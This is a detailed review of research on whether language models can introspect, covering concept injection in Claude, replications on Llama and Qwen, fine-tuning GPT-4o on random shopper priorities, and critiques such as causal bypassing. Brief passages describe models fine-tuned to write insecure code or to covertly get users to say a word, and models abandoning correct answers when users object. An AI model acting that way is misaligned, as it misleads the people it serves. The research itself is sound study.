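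Among the other Claude models, more capable ones didn't reliably do better. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which have the same pretraining as a production model but different post-training, meant to minimise refusals. Some of them often claimed to notice thoughts on control trials. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had considerably higher success rates than false alarm rates. The base models Lindsey tested generally raised many false alarms, and none had a success rate higher than its false alarm rate.

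Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to drawing out the ability, but can't say how much of the gap between the finished models comes from post-training and how much from pretraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that removing the directions that produce refusal raised a model's detection rate about sixfold.

### Checks on the answer "yes"

Lindsey considers a model's ability to detect an injected concept more interesting than its ability to name it. Once a model has said that it notices a thought, an injected vector for "dust" will push it to talk about dust. If the vector also made the model more likely to say yes to any question, the model could report a thought and name it correctly without having noticed anything.

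To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about facts, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections didn't make the model answer yes more often.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Its researchers compared the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", the scores it gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Injection shifted the logits towards "Yes" on the detection question, but also on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This general shift accounted for the whole effect. The researchers note that larger models may not have this problem.

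The two studies also differ in that Lindsey's looked at the model's answers and the other compared logits. An injection can push a model towards "yes" on whether humans breathe underwater without changing its answer from no, and only the logits would show this. Lindsey's check therefore rules out only a bias strong enough to change the model's answers to those twenty questions. A weaker bias might still matter if the model was closer to undecided about whether it had an injected thought. But Opus 4.1 raised no false alarms, so it wasn't close to undecided without an injection.

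Alternatively, the vector may make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the question to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention dust either way, yet Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%). That result is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 31%, so the tendency to talk about dust may explain some of the successes, but probably not most of them.

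The model did much worse without the explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one of them, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described grand concert halls layered within its processing. When Lindsey instead asked "What are you thinking about?", Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than other models, but a model could give the same answer if it merely had an impulse to say the word.

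### Injected thoughts and printed text

Steering vectors come from a model's response to text, so an injection might make the model hallucinate a word in its input text. Lindsey tested this with 50 pairs of a random sentence and an unrelated word. For example, the model might read a sentence about an old clock while Lindsey injected "bread" at the sentence's token positions. The experimenter asked the model what word it thought about when reading the sentence in one version of the trial, and asked it to repeat the sentence in the other.

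A model succeeded on a pair only if it copied the sentence exactly and named something closer to the injected word than to the other nine options. All the tested models did substantially better than chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 performed best at the same layer as in the main experiment.

In this test too, the injected word is chosen at random, and the sentence gives no clue to it. The test measures only whether the model can identify the word, not whether it can detect an injection, because the question assumes that the model is thinking about a word. The test is harder than the main experiment in one respect, because the injection stops at the end of the sentence and the model has to carry the concept forward to its reply.

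Lindsey doesn't find the result especially surprising. Earlier layers represent the input text more directly, while middle and late layers represent more abstract content, so the two questions may lead the model to retrieve information from different layers. The result is also sensitive to wording, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately."

### Disowning a prefilled word

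Users of some language models can write part of the assistant's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

A model could disown a prefilled word such as "bread" by rereading the conversation and judging the word an odd answer, or by consulting its earlier activations, which contain information about what it was going to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations for the sentence preceding the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own, and in the examples Lindsey gives, it invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

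Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often than injecting nothing or a random other concept did. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the model, and the layer that worked best in the other experiments did not work here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to introspect.

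In the prefill experiment, the visible text is the same with or without the injection, so the difference in the answers shows that the model's account of its intentions depends partly on its earlier activations. The experiment can't show that a model correctly reports a hidden change. The model never chose the prefilled word, so "it was an accident" is the right answer whatever the hidden draw, and the injection makes the model's report less accurate.

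Those activations needn't record an intention. The injection changes how the model represents the sentence, so "bread" may seem a sensible response to it. In that case, a model would also accept the word if it used the altered representation to work out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, which shows that the injection left the words intact, but it may have changed some of their associations.

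In the last experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about a word such as "aquariums", then measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most still represented it above the usual level when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. The word is in the prompt, so no randomly drawn concept is hidden from the model, and the researchers, not the model, read the activations. The experiment therefore tests control over internal states, not the ability to report them.

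### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

Large size and post-training may not be enough for a model to pass Lindsey's test. An independent researcher tried the protocol on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the 405B, and found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The trials covered two concepts, love and text in capital letters, with five strengths and two versions of the prompt. The main injection layer was 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Trying other layers and more closely spaced strengths didn't help.

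Opus 4.1 can write coherently and identify the injected concept over a middle range of injection strengths. The researcher found no such range in Llama, which wrote coherently at low strengths without the concept appearing, and named the concept at high strengths but wrote nonsense.

The result is strong evidence about those two concepts under those conditions. None of the 80 trials at each of the five strengths succeeded, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at each strength at about 4%. The result is much weaker evidence about concepts in general. If one concept in five always worked at the right setting and the rest never did, a model would succeed on 20% of trials overall, but two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time. The real differences between concepts are probably less extreme, but Lindsey did find large ones.

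The researcher also ran a compressed copy of Llama that stores its weights less precisely, which could have disrupted the effect of the injection. The researcher suspects that Anthropic's post-training makes the difference, but the experiment included no Claude model, so it couldn't test this. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an earlier replication of the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the Llama model.

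Lederman and Mahowald report positive detection results on the same Llama model. Their scoring could explain much of the apparent conflict with the Llama replication. They calculated detection rates only from replies that were coherent or that denied being able to introspect, and they graded identification separately. A reply that claimed to detect a thought therefore counted as a detection even if it named the wrong concept or none. The replication used Lindsey's stricter rule, which also requires the reply to name the right concept.

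The following invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an experimenter injects "dust" 100 times and gets these replies:

| Reply | Number of replies | Detection among coherent replies | Success under Lindsey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 40 | Left out | No |
| "I don't detect an injected thought" | 42 | No | No |
| "Yes, it is about apples" | 15 | Yes | No |
| "Yes, it is about dust" | 3 | Yes | Yes |
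| Resulting rate | 100 | 18 of 60, or 30% | 3 of 100, or 3% |

If the last three replies had also named apples, the detection rate would still be 30%, but the success rate would be zero. A model would produce this pattern if it could detect that something had happened but couldn't identify what. The 30% would mean little without a low false alarm rate, and leaving out garbled replies can inflate the detection rate. The scoring rule may not explain the whole difference between the two Llama studies, since they used different sets of concepts.

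### Results on newer Claude models

Anthropic returned to injected thoughts in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its main subject is a method called the Jacobian lens, which looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word. The researchers calculate how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not what it happens to be doing in one text. In symbols,

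J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

where the derivative gives the change in the final layer per unit of change at the chosen layer. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token. The direction for "lightning", for example, is the one associated with saying "lightning" now or later.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They then prefilled its reply with a claim that it had detected one, so the model only had to name it. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was also a common answer in Lindsey's false alarms. When the researchers injected a single Jacobian lens direction while the model read the user's message, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Guessing would succeed on at most about 1% of the 100 concepts tested.

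This is much higher than the 20% from 2025, but the two figures measure different abilities. The prefilled text made Sonnet 4.5 claim a detection on every trial, with or without an injection, so the test has no meaningful hit rate or false alarm rate. The method also chooses directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, which makes successful naming less surprising. Still, Sonnet 4.5 said "lightning" at the point where its reply called for the name of the thought, rather than throughout the reply.

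The researchers then used the lens to find out which part of an ordinary steering vector makes a concept reportable. They made vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens component contained only about 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it at its best strength made the model name the concept nearly as often as injecting a pure lens direction did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

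They found a similar pattern when they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item, such as rugby for soccer. When they used pure lens directions for the swap, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the small part of the steering vector and 5% for the leftover part. When they also stopped the leftover part from changing the lens directions in later layers, its effect on this task disappeared.

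These results suggest that a model can put only a small part of its representation of a concept into words. This could help explain why an injected concept sometimes changes a reply even though the model can't name it. But the results only concern how an activation leads to a word, and they don't explain how a model comes to say that it has detected anything.

The reference figure for Claude both detecting and identifying an injected concept is still the roughly 20% that Lindsey measured in Opus 4 and 4.1. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. Only developers can alter the activations of the models most likely to have the ability, so Shiller puts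 the burden on those companies to show that their models are different.

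## Changing the weights and asking the model what changed

Outside researchers can't inject concepts into closed commercial models, but some developers let customers fine-tune them, which changes their weights. This allows a second kind of test, in which the experimenter picks a trait at random, fine-tunes the model on behaviour that follows from it, and then asks the model to describe the trait. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues ran this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), mentioned earlier. Despite their general doubts, Singh and colleagues call this result the most carefully controlled positive one in the literature.

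### From random priorities to self-reports

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 shoppers, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each shopper's two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each attribute, software drew a number from −100 to 100 that set how much the attribute mattered to that shopper. Plunkett and colleagues call these numbers attribute weights, but "priorities" avoids confusion with the model's own weights. A negative priority means the shopper prefers less of the attribute.

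Each shopper takes the option with the higher score,

score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅,

where each p is a priority and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth's priorities are −60 for floor area, 20 for ceiling height, 80 for natural light, −30 for quiet and 50 for walkability. Flat A is large and rather dark, while flat B is smaller and brighter:

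A: (−60 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.5) + (80 × 0.3) + (−30 × 0.6) + (50 × 0.4) = −18

B: (−60 × 0.4) + (20 × 0.2) + (80 × 0.7) + (−30 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.3) = 27

Macbeth chooses flat B. The fine-tuning example describes both flats in ordinary units, such as square feet, and gives the answer "B". The training data does not include the priorities.

Both models learned from the same 5,000 examples, 50 for each shopper. They then made 50 new decisions per shopper, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the priorities that best explained these choices. Fine-tuning may not fully instill the priorities that were drawn, but the learned priorities were close to them, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

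Finally, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, telling them not to state the decision. They averaged ten of these reports per shopper, each from a new conversation, so a model couldn't work out its priorities by rereading its choices. For the invented Macbeth, the results might look like this:

| Attribute | Priority drawn | Learned, from choices | Reported by the altered model | Reported by an unaltered copy |
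|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −50 | 20 | 70 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Natural light | 80 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Quiet | −30 | −20 | 30 | 50 |
| Walkability | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Here the altered model's report correlates with its learned priorities at 0.51. The report correctly ranks natural light first but wrongly describes Macbeth as liking large flats. The unaltered copy's report describes what most people want and correlates with the altered model's priorities at −0.01.

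The real results were similar. Across all 500 priorities, reports correlated with learned priorities at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, far above the near-zero correlations for the unaltered models. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned priorities, so the models had some knowledge of their priorities, but it was incomplete. The unaltered GPT-4o's correlation of 0.10 may have arisen because fine-tuning did not fully replace the model's original preferences, and an unaltered copy could use common sense to guess what was left of them.

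The findings don't seem to depend on the fictional shoppers. In their online summary of *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers mention later experiments in which the models chose on their own behalf, with similar results.

### Further training in self-report

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the altered models on correct reports for 50 of the shoppers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They used the randomly drawn priorities as the correct answers, not the learned ones, because otherwise the models might have improved just by learning to report where fine-tuning had left common-sense priorities in place. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The best figure the researchers cite for people reporting their own priorities is about 0.80.

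They also tested whether the training improved the models' reports of priorities they had not instilled. They introduced 100 new shoppers with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and estimated the models' existing priorities from 100 choices per shopper. Training on reports for the original shoppers raised the correlation between reported and actual priorities from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

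This last result lacks the protection of a hidden draw. A model's existing idea of what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal comes from its earlier training, and its report can come from there too. The two may match because both follow common sense, and the extra training may only have taught the models to express common sense as numbers more accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) suggest the same explanation in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They repeated the experiment on open models and found that all but the smallest reported their priorities better than chance before any fine-tuning.

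A control for this would be to ask the same question about somebody else. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did so with 12 models and nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched it at least as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the fine-tuning. These tests are very different from choosing cereals, so they don't refute the generalization result. But Plunkett and colleagues ran no comparable control on the existing priorities, and without one the improvement is weak evidence of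 self-knowledge.

Other researchers train a separate component to produce the reports. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many models in known ways and used them to train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Attaching the adapter to another fine-tuned model makes that model describe how it has changed. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the method to larger models and more varied behaviour, but does not settle whether the reports are introspection in the strict sense.

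### Risk-seeking models and a single direction

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from Betley and colleagues' *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), which tested broader tendencies. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. When asked to describe their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the models could answer "Risk-seeking", although no training example described them that way. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game where they had to get the user to say a word such as "ring" without saying it themselves. These models could also sometimes describe what they had learned, but *Introspection Adapters* calls the ability unreliable without further training.

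A tendency towards risk or safety is a much weaker hidden draw than 500 random numbers, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Researchers therefore need to compare models trained in both directions. But because the trait is so simple, they can study how it is stored.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would produce the self-descriptions. They used low-rank adapters, which leave a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and add a product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

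(W + cBA)x = Wx + cB(Ax),

where c is a fixed scale. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is just one number. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the layer's output along the direction B, by a larger or smaller amount. This is very close to adding a steering vector.

They compared a rank-1 adapter in one layer with larger adapters throughout the model. They also trained a steering vector directly on the desired behaviour, without changing any weights. The table gives the share of answers that a grader classed as self-aware, meaning that they described the trained behaviour:

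| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single direction was therefore nearly enough, although choosing the best layer after seeing the results may have inflated the rank-1 adapter's performance. The directions for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied one setting's vector in the other, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. They conclude that the models had a separate self-awareness feature for each behaviour rather than a general one.

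Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found the same pattern for risk in Gemma 3 12B. They measured what an adapter added to the activations at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line. In a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the original model already represented such concepts and used them in many tasks, and that fine-tuning pushed its activations towards one of them.

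In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey takes this as a sign that models know their own tendencies partly through a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. But the result also fits a simpler explanation. A direction that represents caution could make the model both choose the safe lottery and answer "safety" when asked which it prefers, without the model having to examine how it makes choices.

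### The common-cause objection

The information argument for hidden draws requires that no text available to the model depends on the draw. Fine-tuning studies meet this condition for pretraining text but not for the fine-tuning examples. The random priorities Z determined every answer in the fine-tuning examples E, so I(Z; E) > 0. Anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his priorities by regression. The model could also have learned about Macbeth from these examples, as it learns about other characters from novels.

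Shiller develops this objection in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* with the example of Spider-Man. Suppose a model has to continue two separate dialogues. In one, a reporter asks Spider-Man whether justice or self-indulgence is the more important virtue. In the other, the Green Goblin invites him to help rule the town. The model will probably have Spider-Man praise justice and refuse the Goblin's offer. His words match his actions because the model produces both from what it learned about Spider-Man, so it doesn't need to introspect. Similarly, a model may produce an assistant's replies from a stored description of the assistant. If fine-tuning adds "likes risks" to this description, the assistant will both take risks and call itself a risk-taker.

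One could reply that comics describe Spider-Man's character, whereas no fine-tuning example described the assistant as risk-seeking. Shiller answers that fine-tuning changes whatever the model uses to produce the behaviour. If a developer fine-tuned a model on scenes in which Spider-Man announces criminal plans, the model would probably also portray him as a villain when discussing the films, even though no example had described him as one. Shiller's objection applies especially well to Plunkett and colleagues' main experiment, since many of its questions were about fictional characters.

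Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the match between reports and behaviour might be "two different effects of the same training data". In one version of this, which Plunkett and colleagues call cached self-knowledge, fine-tuning creates both the priorities and a separate record of them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that a model with such a record would go on calling itself risk-seeking even if its preference for risk disappeared. On Shiller's account, by contrast, changing the stored description would change both the choices and the report.

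### Evidence on how choices and reports are connected

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) offers one reply to the objection. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of the next country they would add to a list. The models did this better than other models trained to predict them, and when further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. These results are hard to explain by general knowledge of AI systems. But a model can make such a prediction by working out the answer silently and reading off the second letter, without monitoring anything. That shortcut is less plausible when a model reports its priorities, because imagining one choice shows which flat it would choose, not how much each attribute counted. The models in *Looking Inward* also failed on more complex tasks.

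Atkinson and colleagues offer more direct evidence that learning a behaviour doesn't automatically produce a correct description of it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes on the choices of 100 characters, without any training in self-report, and tested them at different stages. After 1,000 steps, the 32B model's choices already matched the drawn priorities with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to make the choices about as well but never learned to report them accurately.

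The location of the learned priorities seems to affect how accurately a model reports them. Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in successive groups of layers and found that the 32B model's priorities had moved five or six layers earlier by the time its reports became accurate. The 14B model reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help. Their explanation is that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use the priorities only if they appear early enough. Gemma 4 31B also had its priorities in early layers in a run with accurate reports, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices during training.

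They then tested whether choices and reports relied on the same weights. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the early version of the 32B model and produced inaccurate reports, while the other was added to the later version and produced accurate ones. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical.

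To check these estimates, Atkinson and colleagues kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task survived. Adapters that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. The method only distinguishes groups, because individual adapters' scores overlapped. The researchers note that an accurate adapter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process that drives its choices.

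These results count against cached self-knowledge as the usual explanation, since a separate record wouldn't have to share weights with the choices. They are consistent with Shiller's account, which predicts the same sharing. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause as evidence that a report is grounded, because the same internal state drives both the choice and the report, while Shiller treats it as a reason to doubt that the model is introspecting. The two views are compatible if introspection requires more than grounding. A report can depend on the right state, which meets Lindsey's grounding criterion, without the model representing that state as its own.

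### Editing the weights without examples

Editing the weights directly would remove the fine-tuning examples as a source of the answer. The experimenter would draw a trait at random, calculate a change to the weights that produces it, and apply that change without training the model on any behaviour. The draw would then be independent of every text the model had processed, as in concept injection.

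One way to make such an edit is to add a steering vector to a layer's bias, the constant that some layers add to their output regardless of the input. This has the same effect as injecting the vector at every token position in every conversation. The vector would have to come from the model's existing activations, because trained steering vectors like those of Bozoukov and colleagues are learned from examples of the behaviour.

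Wang and colleagues came close to this in a different task. They fine-tuned a model on distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", after which it could identify the unnamed city as, say, London. They then tried to get the same result without training. They subtracted the model's activations for the code name from those for "London" and added the difference whenever the code name appeared. This also worked well in early layers, even though the calculated vector was very different from the trained one. The model was asked about a city, not about itself, but the experiment shows that training examples aren't always necessary to produce the knowledge.

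A direct edit would still leave two problems. First, the experimenter must know what the edit does, because a random change to millions of weights has no correct description in words. The altered model's choices would therefore have to confirm the trait. Second, a vector for "risk" could make a model say "risky" without any self-examination. Morris and Plunkett argue that ironclad evidence would require an edit that affects only the chosen state and whatever follows from it, which nobody can yet guarantee.

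### Weight changes and injected concepts compared

| | Concept injection | Fine-tuning on a random trait | Direct edit to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No text depends on the draw | The fine-tuning examples depend on it | No text depends on the draw |
| Duration | Chosen tokens in one conversation | Every conversation until someone reverses it | Every conversation until someone reverses it |
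| What a correct report describes | A passing state | A lasting trait | A lasting trait |

The difference in duration affects what researchers can ask. With concept injection, they can mix injected trials with untouched ones. After fine-tuning, every answer comes from the altered model, which has no earlier version of itself to compare with. Bozoukov and colleagues begin one of their questions by telling the model that it has been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way. Such tests measure identification, not detection. To test detection, researchers would have to ask altered and unaltered copies the same neutral question and see which reported a change.

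Lasting changes have the advantage that a trait trained into the weights can affect thousands of choices, so researchers can measure the model's behavior and compare it with its report. But this also weakens any claim to privileged access. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider who sees only one conversation can't know Macbeth's priorities, but one who can ask for more choices can estimate them by regression, as the researchers did.

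## How the manipulation itself can produce a correct report

A fine-tuned model may describe its new taste for risk correctly because training gave it the taste and the description separately. This can happen even if researchers choose the change at random. In November 2025, Morris and Plunkett named the general problem causal bypassing and argued that it affects most experiments in which researchers change a model and then ask about the change.

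### Two routes to the same answer

Morris and Plunkett compare two causal diagrams. In the one researchers hope for, the intervention changes an internal state and that state causes the report:

intervention → state → report

In the other, the intervention has two separate effects, and no arrow runs from the state to the report:

state ← intervention → report

Both diagrams predict reports that match the draw more often than chance. Their predictions would differ only if someone could change the state alone. The report would then change under the first diagram and stay the same under the second.

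The problem also arises when researchers intervene through the prompt. Suppose a tester adds a hint to an exam question, and the model changes its answer and says it used the hint. The model may be describing what happened, or it may have seen the hint in the prompt and assumed that hints influence answers. Morris and Plunkett imagine a similar case in which a person correctly guesses that they are using the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If the person says so only because they have read that people generally do this, they haven't noticed themselves doing it.

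The difference has practical consequences, because a report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that one result, Claude's detection of injected concepts, escaped the problem. One of the vectors was for text in capital letters, made by subtracting the activations for lower-case text from those for upper-case text. This vector has nothing to do with the idea of an injection, so they could see no way for it to make a model report one unless the model had somehow registered the altered state. But the vector could easily make a model talk about capital letters, so they gave detecting an injection much more weight than naming the concept. Lindsey did too, but mainly as evidence of metacognitive representation, whereas Morris and Plunkett were interested in the more basic question of whether the report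 depends on the state at all.

They later added a note to their post conceding that detection might not be safe either, in response to a comment by Shiller.

The word "bypass" is slightly awkward for concept injection, because the injected vector is part of the model's activations. Here it means that the vector influences the wording of the reply as any active concept would, and those words happen to describe the injection correctly.

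### Naming a concept the model would have mentioned anyway

A steered model drifts towards the injected concept whatever the question, sometimes subtly. As Shiller points out, a model with a mild push towards "ocean" might write that it likes to walk on the beach and look at the ocean, rather than just repeat the word. If the same model begins a sentence with "The injected thought is about", it can easily finish with "the ocean". That answer is correct, but it requires no more self-observation than the remark about the beach.

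One way to test for this is to put the concept in the question, so that the model doesn't have to produce it. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried this on 14 open models. The question named one of 50 concepts, and either that concept or one of the five whose vectors were least similar to it was injected. A model that could identify the injected concept should have leaned much further towards "yes" when it matched the one in the question. No model showed a statistically significant difference.

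This is good evidence that a model can name an injected concept without identifying it. If a model says "dust" after an injection of "dust" but is no more likely to confirm having a thought about dust than one about something unrelated, the vector probably produced the word directly. The result also fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings on large open models.

But the test could have missed an ability that appears at only one layer, like Opus 4.1's, because it averaged results over seven layers and five strengths. Mentioning dust in the question may also make a thought about dust seem less out of place, and so harder to notice.

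Another control is to stop the injection before the model replies. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the one recovered from the model's answers. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing would give zero. The result was 0.61 bits with one prompt and 1.05 with a more informative one. Because the injection had stopped, the vector couldn't have produced the word directly. It could still have had an indirect effect, because the model uses the altered activations from earlier positions as it writes. An injected "ocean" might therefore prime the model to mention the sea, much as the word "ocean" in the prompt would.

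A model can also infer the injection from an odd word in its own output. *Introspection or entropy?* gives an example that it credits to Mahowald. A model says it is thinking of trees, notes that nobody has mentioned trees and that language models don't usually bring them up for no reason, and concludes that someone has injected a thought. The injected state did cause this report, but the model reached it through general knowledge about how assistants talk. *Introspection or entropy?* doesn't count this as introspection, though it admits that the case raises an interesting philosophical question. Many psychologists think that people know their own minds largely by this sort of self-interpretation.

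### A general push towards "yes"

A general push towards "yes", the possibility that Lindsey tested with twenty unrelated questions, can be large in the logits without changing any answer. Let L be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Raising L from −10 to −5 increases the probability of a yes from about 0.005% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always says no. Raising L by the same amount, from −2 to 3, increases the probability from 12% to 95%. The same increase in L could therefore change the model's answer about an injection but not its answer about whether the Earth is flat.

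In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the changes in L themselves. (An earlier version of their paper appeared in December 2025 as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*.) They injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths while it read a sentence, and asked whether it had detected a thought there. They counted a detection whenever L rose above its level without an injection. Accuracy was 97.3% at the earliest layer and the highest strength.

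The shift on unrelated questions accounted for the whole effect, as it did when *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested the same model. At that setting, L rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999. The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because L started at −3.96 and was still below zero on average after the rise, which means the model still leaned towards "no".

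The author of *Introspection or entropy?* extended the comparison to the 14 open models, which came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The author gave each model a score:

score = change in L on the detection question − change in L on factual questions.

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score, because an injected thought about dust is relevant to the detection question but not to a question about the shape of the Earth. The mean score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16.

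Scores varied widely around that average. Qwen 1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama 3B scored +3.27, while OLMo 7B scored −2.79 and Qwen 32B scored −2.83. If each model counts as one observation, these four scores alone would widen the confidence interval to at least one logit on either side of the mean. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how another model would behave. A uniform push towards "yes" also cannot explain why the detection question moved much more than the factual ones in some models and much less in others.

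The post's author suggests that injection makes models less confident instead. The more strongly a model favoured "no" before the injection, the further its L tended to move towards "yes". If so, L would rise a lot on a detection question that the model had answered with a very firm "no", even though the model had only become less confident.

To distinguish between these explanations, the author reversed the questions so that "yes" was the correct answer when there was no injection. The table shows how L should move under each explanation.

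| Question | General push towards "yes" | Loss of confidence | Successful detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you detect an injected thought?" | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | Towards yes | Towards yes | Little change |
| "Was this a control trial?" | Towards yes | Towards no, if the model starts at yes | Towards no |
| "Is the Earth round?" | Towards yes | Towards no | Little change |

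The results for whole models were again mixed, and the author suspects that injection has at least two effects at once. The pattern was clearer for individual questions, where large values of L tended to shrink towards zero whether they started out positive or negative. Loss of confidence therefore seems to be an important part of the explanation in open models, though probably not all of it.

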